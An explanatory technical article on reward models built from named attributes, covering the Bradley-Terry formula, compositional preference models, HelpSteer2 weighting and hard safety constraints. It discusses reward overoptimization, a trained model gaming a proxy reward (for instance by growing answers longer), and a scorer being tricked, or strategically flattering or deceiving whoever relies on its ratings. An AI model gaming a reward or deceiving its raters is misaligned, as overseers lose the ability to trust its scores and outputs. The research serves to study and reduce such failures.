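# Reward Models Built from Attributes That Language Models Propose or Score

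## Reward models and the idea of scoring named attributes

A reward model, sometimes called a preference model, takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number that predicts how much people would prefer that answer. Developers use reward models to train chat assistants because a language model in training produces far more answers than people could read. People judge a sample of the answers, developers train a reward model to reproduce those judgments, and the reward model scores the rest. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) cites ChatGPT and Claude as its successes.

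Most reward models return a single number. A smaller family first scores the answer on named attributes, such as factuality or verbosity, and then combines those scores into the final number. In many of these systems a language model scores the attributes, and in some it also chooses them.

### From comparisons to a number

The raw material is usually the pairwise comparison: an annotator sees one prompt with two answers, y1 and y2, and reports which is better. Turning a pile of such choices into numbers takes a rule that links the two. The usual rule is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, and Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, still describe it as standard in RLHF:

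P(a person prefers y1 to y2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(y1) − R(y2))))

R(y1) and R(y2) are the rewards of the two answers, and the formula traces an S-shaped curve called the logistic function. If the reward model gives the first answer 1.5 and the second 0.5, the gap is 1. Since exp(−1) is about 0.37, the formula gives 1/1.37, or about 0.73, which means that 73 people in 100 are predicted to pick the first answer. Two equal rewards give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Aouad et al. also divide the gap by a noise term, β, which represents how erratic the annotators are. With β = 2, a gap of 1 gives only 62%.

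*Compositional Preference Models for Aligning LMs* (Go, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2023) describes how developers build a conventional reward model. They add an output layer that produces a single number to a language model, then train the model until the formula assigns high probability to the annotators' choices. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of that probability. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the annotator chose the answer with reward 1.5 and 1.31 if the annotator chose the other one. In the second case, training pushes the two rewards closer together or reverses their order.

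The formula's prediction depends only on the gap between two answers' rewards, so adding 10 to both doesn't change it. Wang, Dong and colleagues at Nvidia (2024) point out in *HelpSteer2* that a reward of 4 on one prompt therefore need not mean a better answer than a reward of 2 on another. Comparisons also discard how much better one answer is than the other. Two answers that a rater would grade 1 and 5 produce the same label as two answers graded 2 and 3. Finally, one number per answer cannot represent people who prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, because A's number would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's. Attribute-based reward models have this last limit too whenever they add their scores into one number.

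### Two uses of a reward model

One use of a reward model is best-of-n sampling, in which the developer samples n answers to the same prompt, scores each with the reward model and keeps the highest-scoring one. This leaves the language model unchanged but requires generating n answers for every one that a user sees. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives an exact expression for how far the distribution of kept answers moves from the original. Measured in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, the distance is log n − (n − 1)/n. This is about 1.8 for n = 16 and about 4.5 for n = 256, so sampling sixteen times as many answers increases the divergence by a factor of about two and a half.

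The other use is reinforcement learning, which does change the language model. The language model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Each repetition starts from the updated model, so the answers can drift far from the original model's, and developers often add a penalty on that drift. Some methods combine the two uses. For example, the Nvidia team sampled ten answers to each of 20,000 prompts, scored them all, and trained a language model to favour the best of each ten over the worst.

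In both uses, the reward model's score is a proxy reward, a measurable stand-in for the quality people want. Overoptimization is raising this proxy until true quality stops improving or gets worse. For example, if annotators tend to choose longer answers, the reward model can learn to treat length as a sign of quality, and the language model trained against it then writes longer answers whether or not they are better.

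### Language models as judges

In this literature, a judge is a language model that a researcher prompts to evaluate an answer. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gave the practice its usual name, LLM-as-a-judge, and described three forms. In pairwise comparison, the judge picks the better of two answers or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it scores one answer. Reference-guided grading adds a correct solution to the prompt, which helps with mathematics. Pairwise comparison becomes impractical with many answers because the number of pairs grows fast (ten answers make 45). Single-answer grading can miss small differences, and its scores are likely to shift if the judge model changes. Attribute-based systems that use a language model as scorer mostly have the problems of single-answer grading, since every answer needs its own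 score on every attribute.

Language models used as judges in 2023 had basic weaknesses. When Zheng et al. showed them two very similar answers and then swapped the order, GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict in 65% of cases and Claude-v1 in 24%. Padding an answer with a reworded copy of its own list fooled Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 about 90% of the time and GPT-4 about 9% of the time. Even so, GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other.

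Judges have improved a good deal since. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, rate sentences for sentiment and toxicity, and compared the ratings with those of 10 to 15 people per sentence. Across 120 combinations of model, prompt and rating scale, each tried on both sentiment and toxicity, the judges' average rating missed the human average by only 0.11 points on a seven-point scale. Errors on single sentences were larger, around half a point, because overshoots and undershoots cancel in an average. The choice of model mattered most, but changing the scale alone could shift a judge's bias by as much as 0.93 points. Judges rating toxicity from −3 to 3 tended to score too high, and Vaugrante and Hagendorff think this is probably because zero on that scale reads as "neutral" instead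 of as a midpoint.

These were short sentences, and it is harder to rate whether an assistant's answer is factual or considers the user's context. The result is still relevant to attribute scores, since a score such as "factuality 7" depends partly on which model produced it and how the prompt framed the scale.

### The complaint against a single number

With a black-box reward model, nobody can see why an answer scored well. A typical one with eight billion parameters, such as Skywork-Reward, condenses each answer into 4,096 unnamed internal numbers and computes the reward from those. Wang, Xiong and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which 40% of a high score came from an answer's helpfulness and 60% from its length. Anyone who could see that split would distrust the score and could correct it by setting the share for length to zero, but a black-box reward model doesn't output the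 split. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) opens with the same objection to scalar rewards, that it is hard to tell why a particular answer received a high or low score.

*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for looking inside reward models, can track how the gap between two answers' rewards builds up layer by layer. This shows where in the network a preference forms, but not which attribute of the answers it is based on. In Skywork-Reward, the gap typically did not reach half its final size until about 90% of the way through the network.

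The alternative is to begin with the names. Choose K attributes, score the answer on each, multiply each score by a weight, and add:

R(y) = w1 × s1(y) + w2 × s2(y) + … + wK × sK(y)

Suppose the two answers from before, with rewards of 1.5 and 0.5, are scored on only two attributes, factuality with weight 0.8 and detail with weight 0.6. The better answer scores 1.5 on factuality and 0.5 on detail, for a reward of 1.2 + 0.3 = 1.5. The other scores −0.5 and 1.5, for a reward of −0.4 + 0.9 = 0.5. The gap is still 1 and the prediction is still 73%, but the gap can now be split by attribute, with factuality adding 1.6 and detail subtracting 0.6. A person who disagrees with the ranking can check whether the factuality scores are right, or argue that the weight on detail is too low.

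### Three jobs

Any such system needs someone or something to propose the attributes, score each answer on them, and set the weights. Shan and Shao divide rubric systems in nearly the same way, into a generator, an evaluator and an aggregator. It helps to treat these tasks separately because different people or models can do them and because they fail in different ways. The proposer can omit something people care about, the scorer can measure something other than the named attribute, and the weights can overfit to quirks of the data used to set them.

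Proposing an attribute includes defining it, and the definition may not match what a reader would guess from the label. The rater guidelines in *HelpSteer* (2023), an earlier Nvidia dataset, define correctness as having no factual mistakes and covering everything the instruction required, so an accurate but incomplete answer loses points for correctness. Under the same guidelines, repetition lowers the coherence score.

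The main designs divide the work as follows.

| Design | Who proposes the attributes | Who scores the answers | Where the weights come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compositional preference models (Go and colleagues) | Researchers | A prompted language model | Fitted to people's choices |
| Multi-attribute reward models: HelpSteer2 | Researchers | Raters, whose scores a trained model then learns to predict | Researchers, by trial on a benchmark |
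| Multi-attribute reward models: ArmoRM | Researchers, through the datasets they built | Raters or a language model, whose scores a trained model then learns to predict | Fitted to preference pairs, and different for each prompt |
| Generated rubrics (Shan and Shao) | A language model, usually for one prompt at a time | Usually a language model acting as judge | Attached to the criteria, or learned |
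| Attributes discovered in preference data | A language model that reads people's choices | A language model | Fitted to people's choices |

Wang, Xiong and colleagues built the reward model ArmoRM. Go and colleagues proposed the last design as future work, suggesting that language models might discover the attributes as well as score them.

People contribute to these systems at different points. HelpSteer2 required the most human work, with about 1,000 annotators and at least three of them grading each answer on five attributes. In compositional preference models, people only say which of two answers they prefer, and their judgment enters through the weights fitted to those choices. In a rubric system, a language model can both propose and score the criteria, in which case human judgment may enter only through the model's training.

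### What attribute scores should buy

One claimed advantage of attribute-based reward models is interpretability. Go and colleagues argue that these models break a hard question, such as whether a text is preferable, into easier ones, such as whether it is easy to read or informative, which are easier for a language model to answer and for a person to inspect. In a post with the same title as the paper, *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs*, a co-author goes further, calling the chosen attributes "trivially interpretable" and interpreting each weight as the importance of its attribute to a preference judgment. Both interpretations require each score to measure the attribute it is named after. If a factuality score mostly tracks how confident an answer sounds, the breakdown is easy to read but wrong.

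The other claim is that an attribute-based reward model is more robust, meaning it should withstand more optimization before true quality suffers. The argument is that a model with fewer fitted parameters has less room to fit accidents in the preference data. In the paper's comparison, fine-tuning a conventional reward model adjusted three billion parameters, while the compositional model fitted only about one per attribute. "It is really hard to reward-hack with only 13 parameters at hand!" the post's author writes. That count covers only the weights, though. The scorer is still a language model with billions of parameters, and an answer that tricks it into giving a high factuality score raises the total just as a factual answer would.

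## Compositional preference models

The count of 13 parameters comes from compositional preference models, which Go and colleagues presented in 2024 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They use "compositional" loosely, as one of them conceded to a sceptical reader on the forum LessWrong. It means only that the total score is a sum of attribute scores.

### From thirteen questions to one number

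Go and colleagues picked thirteen attributes that they believed influenced people's choices. Eight are merits: helpfulness, specificity, grasp of the user's intent, factuality, ease of understanding, relevance, readability and sufficient detail. The other five are faults: bias, repetition, excessive length, ignoring the user's context, and ignoring their cultural or individual preferences. The researchers also added the answer's length in tokens (the word fragments that language models process) because it helped on one of their two datasets.

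For each attribute, the scorer gets a prompt containing the conversation, a question about whether the reply has the attribute, an explanation of what 1 and 10 mean, and an instruction to return a number "and nothing else". On factuality, 1 means egregiously incorrect and 10 means fully correct. The scales for faults are reversed, so on "biased", 1 means very biased and 10 means not biased at all, and on "too-long", 1 means too long and 10 means not too long. A high score is therefore good on every attribute, and a positive weight on "biased" means that people preferred the less biased answer, which is easy to misread. The reversed scales may also confuse the scorer, since the prompt asks whether a reply is biased but defines 10 as not biased at all.

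Each question goes to the scorer in a separate prompt, so a model rating readability can't see its own factuality rating or the weights used to combine the ratings. In their blog post, Go and colleagues argue that this narrow task makes it harder for the scorer to choose ratings strategically, for instance to flatter or deceive whoever relies on them. They did not test this. Separate prompts do prevent the model from copying a rating it has just given, but an answer that looks good overall can still get high ratings on all thirteen questions.

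The paper compares two scorers, the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 and the openly available Flan-T5-XL, which has three billion parameters. Both always output the most likely number, so repeating a question gives the same score.

The next step puts the scores on a common scale. For each attribute, the method subtracts the average score in the training data and divides by the standard deviation, so that 0 stands for an average answer and 1 for an answer one standard deviation above it. Then, for each pair of answers that a person compared, it takes the difference between the two standardized scores on each attribute and fits a logistic regression to predict the person's choice. This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, with the gap between the two rewards written as a weighted sum:

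R(y1) − R(y2) = w1 × d1 + w2 × d2 + … + w14 × d14

Here d1 is the difference between the answers on the first attribute, w1 is that attribute's weight, and so on through all fourteen. The fit includes a penalty for large weights, which keeps it from fitting noise. Go and colleagues chose the type and strength of the penalty by cross-validation, which repeatedly fits the model on four-fifths of the training data and checks it on the remaining fifth. They wanted the penalty to remove all but the most important attributes, but on the dataset for which they published the weights, none of the fourteen weights was zero with either scorer.

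Once the weights are set, the model can score a single answer without pairing it with another. The reward is the weighted sum of the answer's standardized scores, so an average answer gets 0.

The human choices came from two public datasets, with 20,000 comparisons sampled from each. HH-RLHF, from Anthropic, contains pairs of replies that language models wrote to a user. SHP, the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, contains pairs of replies that people wrote to Reddit posts.

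### A worked example

One HH-RLHF prompt asks what a person can create with Java programming. One reply describes Java as a language designed to create applications that run on a computer, and the other is the single word "Robots". The paper gives five of GPT-3.5's standardized scores for each reply. Multiplying them by the weights fitted to GPT-3.5's scores shows how the model ranks the replies.

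| Attribute | Weight | Score, Java sentence | Score, "Robots" | Added to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.246 | 1.209 | 0.509 | 0.172 |
| Enough detail | 0.235 | 0.913 | −0.075 | 0.232 |
| Factuality | 0.187 | 1.690 | −0.569 | 0.422 |
| Readability | 0.184 | 0.559 | 0.559 | 0 |
| Considers context | 0.043 | 2.117 | −0.239 | 0.101 |
| Weighted sum | | 1.02 | 0.09 | 0.93 |

A gap of 0.93 gives 1/(1 + exp(−0.93)), so on these five attributes alone, the model predicts that about 72% of people would choose the sentence about Java. These five carry a little under two-thirds of the total weight. The paper gives no scores for the other nine attributes, which would change the prediction.

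Nearly half of the gap comes from factuality, which is odd, because people do program robots in Java and "Robots" is therefore a true answer. The raw marks behind the standardized scores can be worked out from the paper's other examples. All the factuality scores it prints differ by multiples of 0.28, and the lowest and highest are exactly nine steps of that size apart, so they must correspond to marks of 1 and 10. The average mark was then about 4, the Java sentence got 10 out of 10, and "Robots" got 2.

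If GPT-3.5 had marked both replies as equally factual, the gap would have been 0.51 and the prediction 62%. The ranking would be the same, but for different reasons. The check suggests that GPT-3.5's factuality mark partly reflected how little detail the answer gave, and a mistake like that directly affects the total.

### Stability when the data changes

Go and colleagues first asked how much a reward model depends on the particular comparisons it learned from. They split the training data into two non-overlapping halves of 10,000 pairs and fitted reward model A on one half and B on the other. Flan-T5-Large, a language model with 780 million parameters, wrote up to 256 answers to each of 100 held-out prompts. For each n, they took the answer that A scored highest among n answers and compared A's score for it with B's. If A's high scores result from accidents in its half of the data, B will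 not score those answers as highly, and the gap between the two scores will widen as n grows.

The test compared compositional models with a black-box reward model built from the same Flan-T5-XL. The gap stayed much smaller for the compositional models, even at n = 256, and swapping the roles of A and B did not change the result. With GPT-3.5 as scorer, the test stopped at n = 16 because the computing budget was limited. Scoring all 25,600 answers on thirteen attributes would have taken more than 330,000 prompts.

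The researchers then varied the amount of preference data from 100 to 10,000 pairs. Two compositional models agreed with each other consistently once each was trained on more than about 500 pairs. Black-box models agreed poorly, especially when trained on few pairs. This is the paper's most practical finding for a developer who can collect only a few hundred human comparisons.

This finding is about consistency, though, which is easy to achieve with only fourteen numbers to fit. A reward model with arbitrary weights chosen beforehand would show no gap between A and B at all. A and B also used the same scorer, so any errors GPT-3.5 made in judging factuality affected both models in the same way and would not show up in the gap.

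In a second experiment, Go and colleagues compared the models trained on 10,000 pairs with an existing reward model for each dataset, a version of the language model DeBERTa trained on a larger and more varied collection of comparisons. They selected answers by this reference model's score and measured how far the other models' scores differed from it. All the models' scores rose along with the reference, and the compositional models stayed closer to it. The researchers take this as a sign that the compositional models generalize better, assuming that a model trained on more data is closer to the truth.

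### The synthetic test for overoptimization

Overoptimization is hard to measure against real people, because someone would have to judge thousands of selected answers. Go and colleagues instead followed Gao, Schulman and Hilton in treating the reference model's scores as the truth. This "gold model" relabelled the training pairs, and each method built a proxy from the new labels. Best-of-n then picked the answers with the highest proxy scores. The average proxy score rises with n by construction, so the test is whether the average gold score rises too.

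The paper summarizes the result with a rank correlation between the average proxy score and the average gold score across values of n. A value of 1 means the gold score rose every time the proxy score did, and a value near 0 means gains in the proxy score did not predict gains in the gold score. The table shows these correlations and the win rates from a separate experiment in which a language model judged the selected answers. The win rates include standard errors where the researchers repeated the trial.

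| Reward model | Rank correlation, HH-RLHF | Rank correlation, SHP | Win rate, HH-RLHF | Win rate, SHP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compositional, GPT-3.5 as scorer | 0.997 | 0.981 | 0.810 | 0.672 |
| Compositional, Flan-T5-XL as scorer | 0.926 | 0.928 | 0.742 (± 0.034) | 0.580 (± 0.045) |
| Black-box, Flan-T5-XL | 0.665 | 0.057 | 0.588 (± 0.030) | 0.564 (± 0.037) |
| Reference model, trained on more data | n/a | n/a | 0.829 (± 0.050) | 0.619 (± 0.060) |

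On SHP, the black-box proxy had a correlation of only 0.057, so selecting more strongly by the proxy had almost no consistent relation to the gold score. The Flan-T5 compositional model, which used the same underlying language model and data, had a correlation of 0.928.

The near-perfect correlations for GPT-3.5 are weaker evidence because they cover only n up to 16. Best-of-n changes the answers much less at n = 16 than at n = 256, and the proxy and gold scores diverge more as n grows. The correlation can also still be 1 when the gold score rises slightly while the proxy score rises sharply. The plots of the scores do show a smaller gap for the compositional models, and the divergence starts later.

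Named attributes also let the researchers see how selection was changing the answers, whereas a black-box model would have shown only a single rising score. As n grew, the scores for detail and for considering the user's context rose much more than readability did, and past a certain n the context score rose faster still and finished highest. Someone supervising such a process could see from these scores that it was producing fuller answers without making them much easier to read.

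### Win rates with Claude 2 as judge

To test whether selection by a compositional model gives better answers, Go and colleagues took 16 answers to each prompt and compared the one a reward model scored highest with one drawn at random from the same 16. Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023, rated both. They chose it because it had played no part in scoring the attributes, although the judging prompt named several qualities that were also on the attribute list. A reward model that chose at random would win about half the time.

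On HH-RLHF, the Flan-T5 compositional model won 74% of these contests and the black-box model won 59%. This difference is more than three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. On SHP, they won 58% and 56%, a difference smaller than the errors of around four points. Only the HH-RLHF result therefore supports the claim that compositional models select better answers than black-box models of the same size.

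GPT-3.5 did better on both as the scorer, but this result comes from a single trial with no standard error, and GPT-3.5 is a stronger model than the three-billion-parameter one it was compared with. The comparison suggests that a better scorer helps. Go and colleagues found further support for this when they ran the method with Flan-T5 models from 80 million to three billion parameters, and both the win rate and the agreement with the reference model improved steadily with size.

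The black-box reference model had the highest win rate in the table on HH-RLHF, 82.9%. On SHP it won 61.9%, behind GPT-3.5's 67.2%, though the researchers advise caution about that ordering. So a black-box reward model with enough preference data can at least keep up with the compositional one. Go and colleagues showed that attributes and a pretrained scorer make up for scarce data, but not that attributes beat black boxes in general.

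No person judged any of the outputs, which the paper lists as a limitation. The blog post by Go and colleagues nonetheless ends by wrongly claiming that the model outperforms a standard one "in terms of human evaluation".

### Whether splitting the question helps

The compositional model differs from the black-box one in two ways. It uses a pretrained language model's judgment instead of learning human preferences from scratch, and it splits that judgment into fourteen parts. Either difference could explain the higher win rate. An extra experiment, added in response to the paper's reviewers, separates their effects.

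Go and colleagues rebuilt the Flan-T5 model on HH-RLHF with different numbers of attributes. They put helpfulness first regardless of its weight, so the smallest model amounts to asking one overall question, and added the others in order of importance. The win rate was 0.707 with helpfulness alone, 0.715 with three attributes, 0.754 with six, 0.735 with ten and 0.742 with all fourteen, with standard errors between 0.024 and 0.038. These are averages over five trials according to the paper's text and ten according to the table's caption.

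The researchers conclude that decomposition "can have additional benefit", but these numbers are too noisy to show a benefit. The gap between one question and fourteen is 0.035, with a standard error of about 0.045 if the trials were independent. The gap between one question and the best six is 0.047, roughly one standard error, and picking the best of five configurations after seeing the results inflates it. The dip after six attributes may be noise, or it may come from overlap, as the paper suggests, since the attributes mostly correlate positively with one another.

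The single helpfulness question beat the trained black-box model, 0.707 to 0.588. That gap is about three-quarters of the compositional model's advantage, achieved without any decomposition. A reviewer noticed this, and the researchers replied that 10,000 comparisons may have been too few to train the black-box model well, while the prompted model could use what it had learned from a huge body of text. This explanation also fits the reference model's high win rate.

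In another check, GPT-3.5 reworded the description of every attribute, and the win rate was 0.717, with a standard error of 0.023. The researchers report no significant change from 0.742 and conclude that the method tolerates rewording. That is reasonable, but the 0.025 drop they treat as noise is not much smaller than the 0.035 gain they treat as a benefit of decomposition. The rewording also reversed the direction of some of the backward questions. One prompt now asked whether the reply "presents an objective and impartial perspective", with 10 for completely unbiased. If the original phrasing had badly confused Flan-T5, this change should have raised the win rate, but it didn't.

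One plausible reason for a small real gain is that single marks from 1 to 10 often tie. Among 16 candidates with the same helpfulness mark, best-of-n has to choose arbitrarily, whereas a weighted sum of fourteen scores rarely ties. On this account, extra attributes help by making the scale finer, regardless of which attributes they are. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), a later study of single-answer grading, tested models on a five-point scale, taking GPT-4's preferences as the standard. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model gave the better answer a strictly higher rating only 50.1% of the time, and the smaller InternLM2.5 did so 16.9% of the time. Many of the failures were ties.

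Newer work hasn't settled whether narrow questions are easier for a language model. *JudgeProfile* (2026) measured how often 19 language-model judges agreed with one another, across all 171 pairs. When each judge read an item once, two judges agreed on the overall preference 76.7% of the time and on individual attributes 76.5%, across 87 attributes. Agreement rose to 81.0% on a core set of 20 attributes, but judges had already answered those consistently. Under a protocol designed to keep only stable verdicts, all 171 pairs agreed more often on attributes than on the overall preference. The benefit seems to come from removing questions that judges answer erratically, and the thirteen attributes of Go and colleagues went through no such filter. *Structured Multi-Criteria Evaluation of Large Language Models with Fuzzy Analytic Hierarchy Process* (2026) describes systematic comparisons of holistic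 and multi-criteria judging as still insufficiently understood.

Splitting a comparison into sub-questions can be useful even if it doesn't improve accuracy, because when two judges disagree, a person can find the sub-question they disagree on. This is the rationale for *SESSE* (2026), a judging method that splits comparisons this way. In the Java example, splitting the question made the doubtful factuality mark visible. *SESSE* collects its criteria from cases where the judge's overall verdict was wrong, rather than using a list written in advance.

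### Replacing the hand-written list

In the blog post, Go and colleagues name human curation as the method's main limitation. People choose the attributes and write the prompts, and they may not know what to ask about an answer from a system that outperforms them. Go and colleagues also suggest applying the idea recursively, to break a hard question about a long answer into simple ones about single claims.

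*Dataset Featurization* (Bravansky, Kubon and colleagues, 2025) removes the human from the first step. Its pipeline starts from 1,000 preferred answers in each dataset. GPT-4o compares each answer with five others drawn at random and writes five short descriptions of what sets it apart. Clustering then merges near-duplicates, GPT-4o marks which descriptions are true of which answers, and the pipeline drops descriptions that hold for fewer than 5% of the answers. The pipeline builds the final set one description at a time, each time adding the one that, when included in the prompt of a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, most improves that model's prediction of the answers' text. The goal at this stage is to describe the answers well, and the only preference information the pipeline uses is that its starting answers were the preferred ones.

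The remaining steps are nearly the same as in the original method. A GPT-4 model scores each answer from 1 to 10 on each attribute, though it scores five attributes per prompt instead of one, and a linear model learns the weights from human choices. Bravansky and colleagues discarded attributes whose scores hardly varied. They then compared their models with one built on the hand-picked list. They reported each model's accuracy in predicting held-out human choices, which Go and colleagues had not published, and its win rate with GPT-4 Turbo as judge.

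| Attributes | Accuracy, HH-RLHF | Win rate, HH-RLHF | Accuracy, SHP | Win rate, SHP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 hand-picked | 68.9% | 81% | 65.9% | 56.2% |
| 5 generated | 63.6% | 83% | 61.9% | 65.1% |
| 14 generated | 65.5% | 82% | 65.8% | 68.5% |
| 50 generated | 68.1% | 80% | 67.9% | 55% |

The generated list matched the hand-written one on SHP with the same number of attributes and beat it by two points with fifty. On HH-RLHF it trailed by more than three points with fourteen attributes and by a little under one with fifty. The paper's claim that the generated attributes match the hand-picked ones on every measure, with superior accuracy, holds for SHP but not for HH-RLHF. Still, the more important result is that a list generated without human curation came close to one that researchers had thought about.

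The win rates are harder to interpret because they don't rise with the number of attributes, and on SHP they fall from 68.5% to 55% as accuracy improves. Bravansky and colleagues don't report standard errors for the win rates. In the original experiments, the standard errors were three to six points. Either the figures are noisy or GPT-4 Turbo tends to choose different replies from the Reddit users whose choices the model learned to predict.

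In the stability test, which fits two models on separate halves of the data, the generated attributes did about as well as the hand-picked ones on HH-RLHF and better on SHP. The most stable SHP model used only five attributes. Bravansky and colleagues suspect that SHP preferences vary so much from pair to pair that a model with more attributes fits noise. This qualifies the argument that having few parameters makes a model robust, since going from five weights to fifty was enough to reduce stability.

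The generated attributes are readable, but many are not reasons a person would give. The HH-RLHF list has "includes educational content" and "is structured with clear, distinct sections", but also "lacks detailed descriptions of olive oil benefits". Attributes that describe something missing are true of almost every answer, so they easily pass the 5% threshold. The SHP list contains "ends with a non-alphabetic character". Hand-picking at least ensures that each attribute is a quality somebody might care about.

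Other successors changed the scoring step. *From Weights to Words* (2026) still scores named dimensions and fits a linear model to the scores, but for each dimension it has a language model compare options two at a time. Each option takes part in about 30 comparisons. The judge sees every pair in both orders, the method keeps only verdicts that are the same in both, and a Bradley–Terry fit turns the wins and losses into scores. The paper's reason is that the standard a judge applies for a 7 can drift from one option to the next, while a direct comparison depends only on the two options being compared. This scheme would turn Go and colleagues' thirteen questions per answer into hundreds, which is practical for a short list of options but much less so inside reinforcement learning.

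*Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) adds a few readable measurements (response length, signs of refusal, a toxicity score, and the answer's similarity to the prompt) to a black-box reward model. Its best version, built on DeBERTa, reached an AUC of 0.84, meaning that a randomly chosen preferred answer outscored a randomly chosen rejected one 84% of the time. These measurements improve interpretability less than a compositional model does, because the text still affects the reward through numbers with no named meaning, and the researchers needed separate explanation tools to estimate what drove the predictions.

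In *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026), a language model compares two texts as wholes, picks a winner and justifies the choice. A statistical model then uses the justifications to estimate each text's score on each feature, assuming that the judge is more likely to cite a feature the more that feature favours the winner. The feature scores add up to the overall verdict, as in a compositional model, but here they explain a judgment the language model has already made. The paper demonstrates the method on two sets of 100 school essays that people had graded, so it is unclear how well it would work on an assistant's answers.

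## Combining attribute scores into one reward

Aggregation turns an answer's attribute scores into one reward. Compositional preference models aggregate with a weighted sum in which each attribute has the same weight for every prompt and user.

Other designs let the weights vary with the prompt, so that safety counts for more in a question about explosives than in one about fractions. The weights can also vary with the person or community whose preferences the model predicts. Alternatively, a designer can take an attribute out of the sum and make it a hard constraint, which an answer must meet however well it scores on other attributes. A sum with fixed weights is the easiest of these designs to interpret, and Nvidia built some of the best-documented examples.

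### Fixed weights on trained outputs

Go and colleagues prompted a language model separately for each attribute, whereas a multi-attribute reward model produces all its scores in one pass. To build one, developers replace the layer of a language model that predicts the next word with an output head, a small layer that turns the model's internal state at the end of an answer into one number per attribute. They then train the model to reduce the squared difference between these numbers and the answers' ratings.

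For HelpSteer2, human raters graded 21,362 answers from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Wang, Dong and colleagues discarded about half of the annotations to get consistent ones. In the final data, agreement between raters, measured by a version of Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect, 0 is chance), was 0.79 for both helpfulness and correctness but only 0.43 for both coherence and complexity. The reward model therefore learns coherence and complexity from much noisier targets.

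The rater guidelines describe helpfulness as the "overall quality rating", so this weighted sum adds a rating of the whole answer to ratings of its individual attributes. Helpfulness and correctness also have a correlation of 0.94, so they measure nearly the same thing.

The table shows the weights the researchers used for two reward models, one built on Llama 3 70B and the other on Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B. It also shows two sample ratings from the guidelines. The prompt contains a paragraph about a pop song and asks whether the paragraph includes religious comments, yes or no. One reply is "No" and the other gives the same answer in a full sentence.

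| Attribute | Weight, 70B model | Weight, 340B model | Rating of "No" | Rating of the full sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.65 | 0.30 | 4 | 3 |
| Correctness | 0.80 | 0.74 | 4 | 4 |
| Coherence | 0.45 | 0.46 | 4 | 4 |
| Complexity | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0 | 1 |
| Verbosity | −0.40 | −0.33 | 0 | 2 |

A 70B model that predicted these ratings exactly would give "No" a reward of 7.6 and the sentence 6.7. Of the gap of 0.9, helpfulness contributes 0.65 and the penalty on verbosity 0.80, while complexity takes back 0.55 because the sentence uses slightly more advanced language. With the 340B weights, the gap is 0.49. (The paper prints the 340B model's helpfulness weight as "0, 3", which must mean 0.3, since the list otherwise has one entry too many.)

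These weights came from "a search for optimal weights", not from raters. Wang, Dong and colleagues don't describe the search further, but they list the weights as their settings for *RewardBench* (2024), which tests whether a reward model scores the better of two answers higher. If they ran the search on the benchmark's own cases, which seems likely, the reported accuracy is too high, though probably only slightly, because the search tuned only five numbers and the benchmark has 2,985 cases.

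To train language models, the same researchers used a different sum, with weights of 0.65 for helpfulness, 0.8 for correctness and 0.45 for coherence. It has no term for complexity and drops the penalty on verbosity. They report that this sum best separated the better answers from the worse ones on RewardBench prompts, which is hard to reconcile with their use of five terms on the benchmark itself.

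After reinforcement learning with the three-term sum, the language model's answers were no longer than before, averaging 1,497 characters against 1,514. This supports the claim in Nvidia's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) that reward models trained on several ratings are better than pairwise ones at separating helpfulness from mere length. The evidence is weak, though, because the run lasted only 64 steps, and Wang, Dong and colleagues did not train a pairwise reward model on the same answers for comparison. They compared datasets instead, and Llama 3 70B reached 88.8% on RewardBench after training on HelpSteer2 and 73.9% after training on HH-RLHF. HelpSteer2's careful ratings may explain the higher score, whether or not separate attributes helped.

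A large weight on correctness did not make the language model more truthful either. Its score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model chooses true statements over common falsehoods, fell from 0.603 to 0.563 in the same run. Wang, Dong and colleagues suspect that the model got worse at multiple-choice questions because the training prompts contained too few of them.

### Hard constraints

Another example in the HelpSteer2 guidelines shows that a weighted sum can give an unsafe reply a positive reward. The prompt asks for a list of ways to prevent and treat eczema. The reply says that eczema is a sign of a tainted body and soul and recommends spiritual guidance. It gets 1 for helpfulness, 0 for correctness, 3 for coherence, 2 for complexity and 1 for verbosity. It also fails a separate pass-or-fail safety check, but the reward model has no output for that check. With the 70B weights, its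 reward is 2.70, and the largest contribution, 1.35, comes from coherence.

The other sample reply, a sensible list, earns 6.75, so the sum ranks this pair correctly. But a reply that says only "Sorry, I can't help with that" would probably get 4 for coherence and 0 for everything else under the guidelines, for a reward of 1.8. The sum would then rank an insulting and unsafe answer above a harmless refusal.

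With ordinary weights, a good score on one attribute can compensate for a bad score on another. A hard constraint prevents this for safety by giving every unsafe answer a fixed reward lower than any the sum can produce. With the 70B weights, the sum can range from −1.6 to 9.8, so a fixed reward of −2 would work. A designer could get the same effect inside the sum by scoring safety as 0 or 1 and giving it a weight above 11.4, the width of that range.

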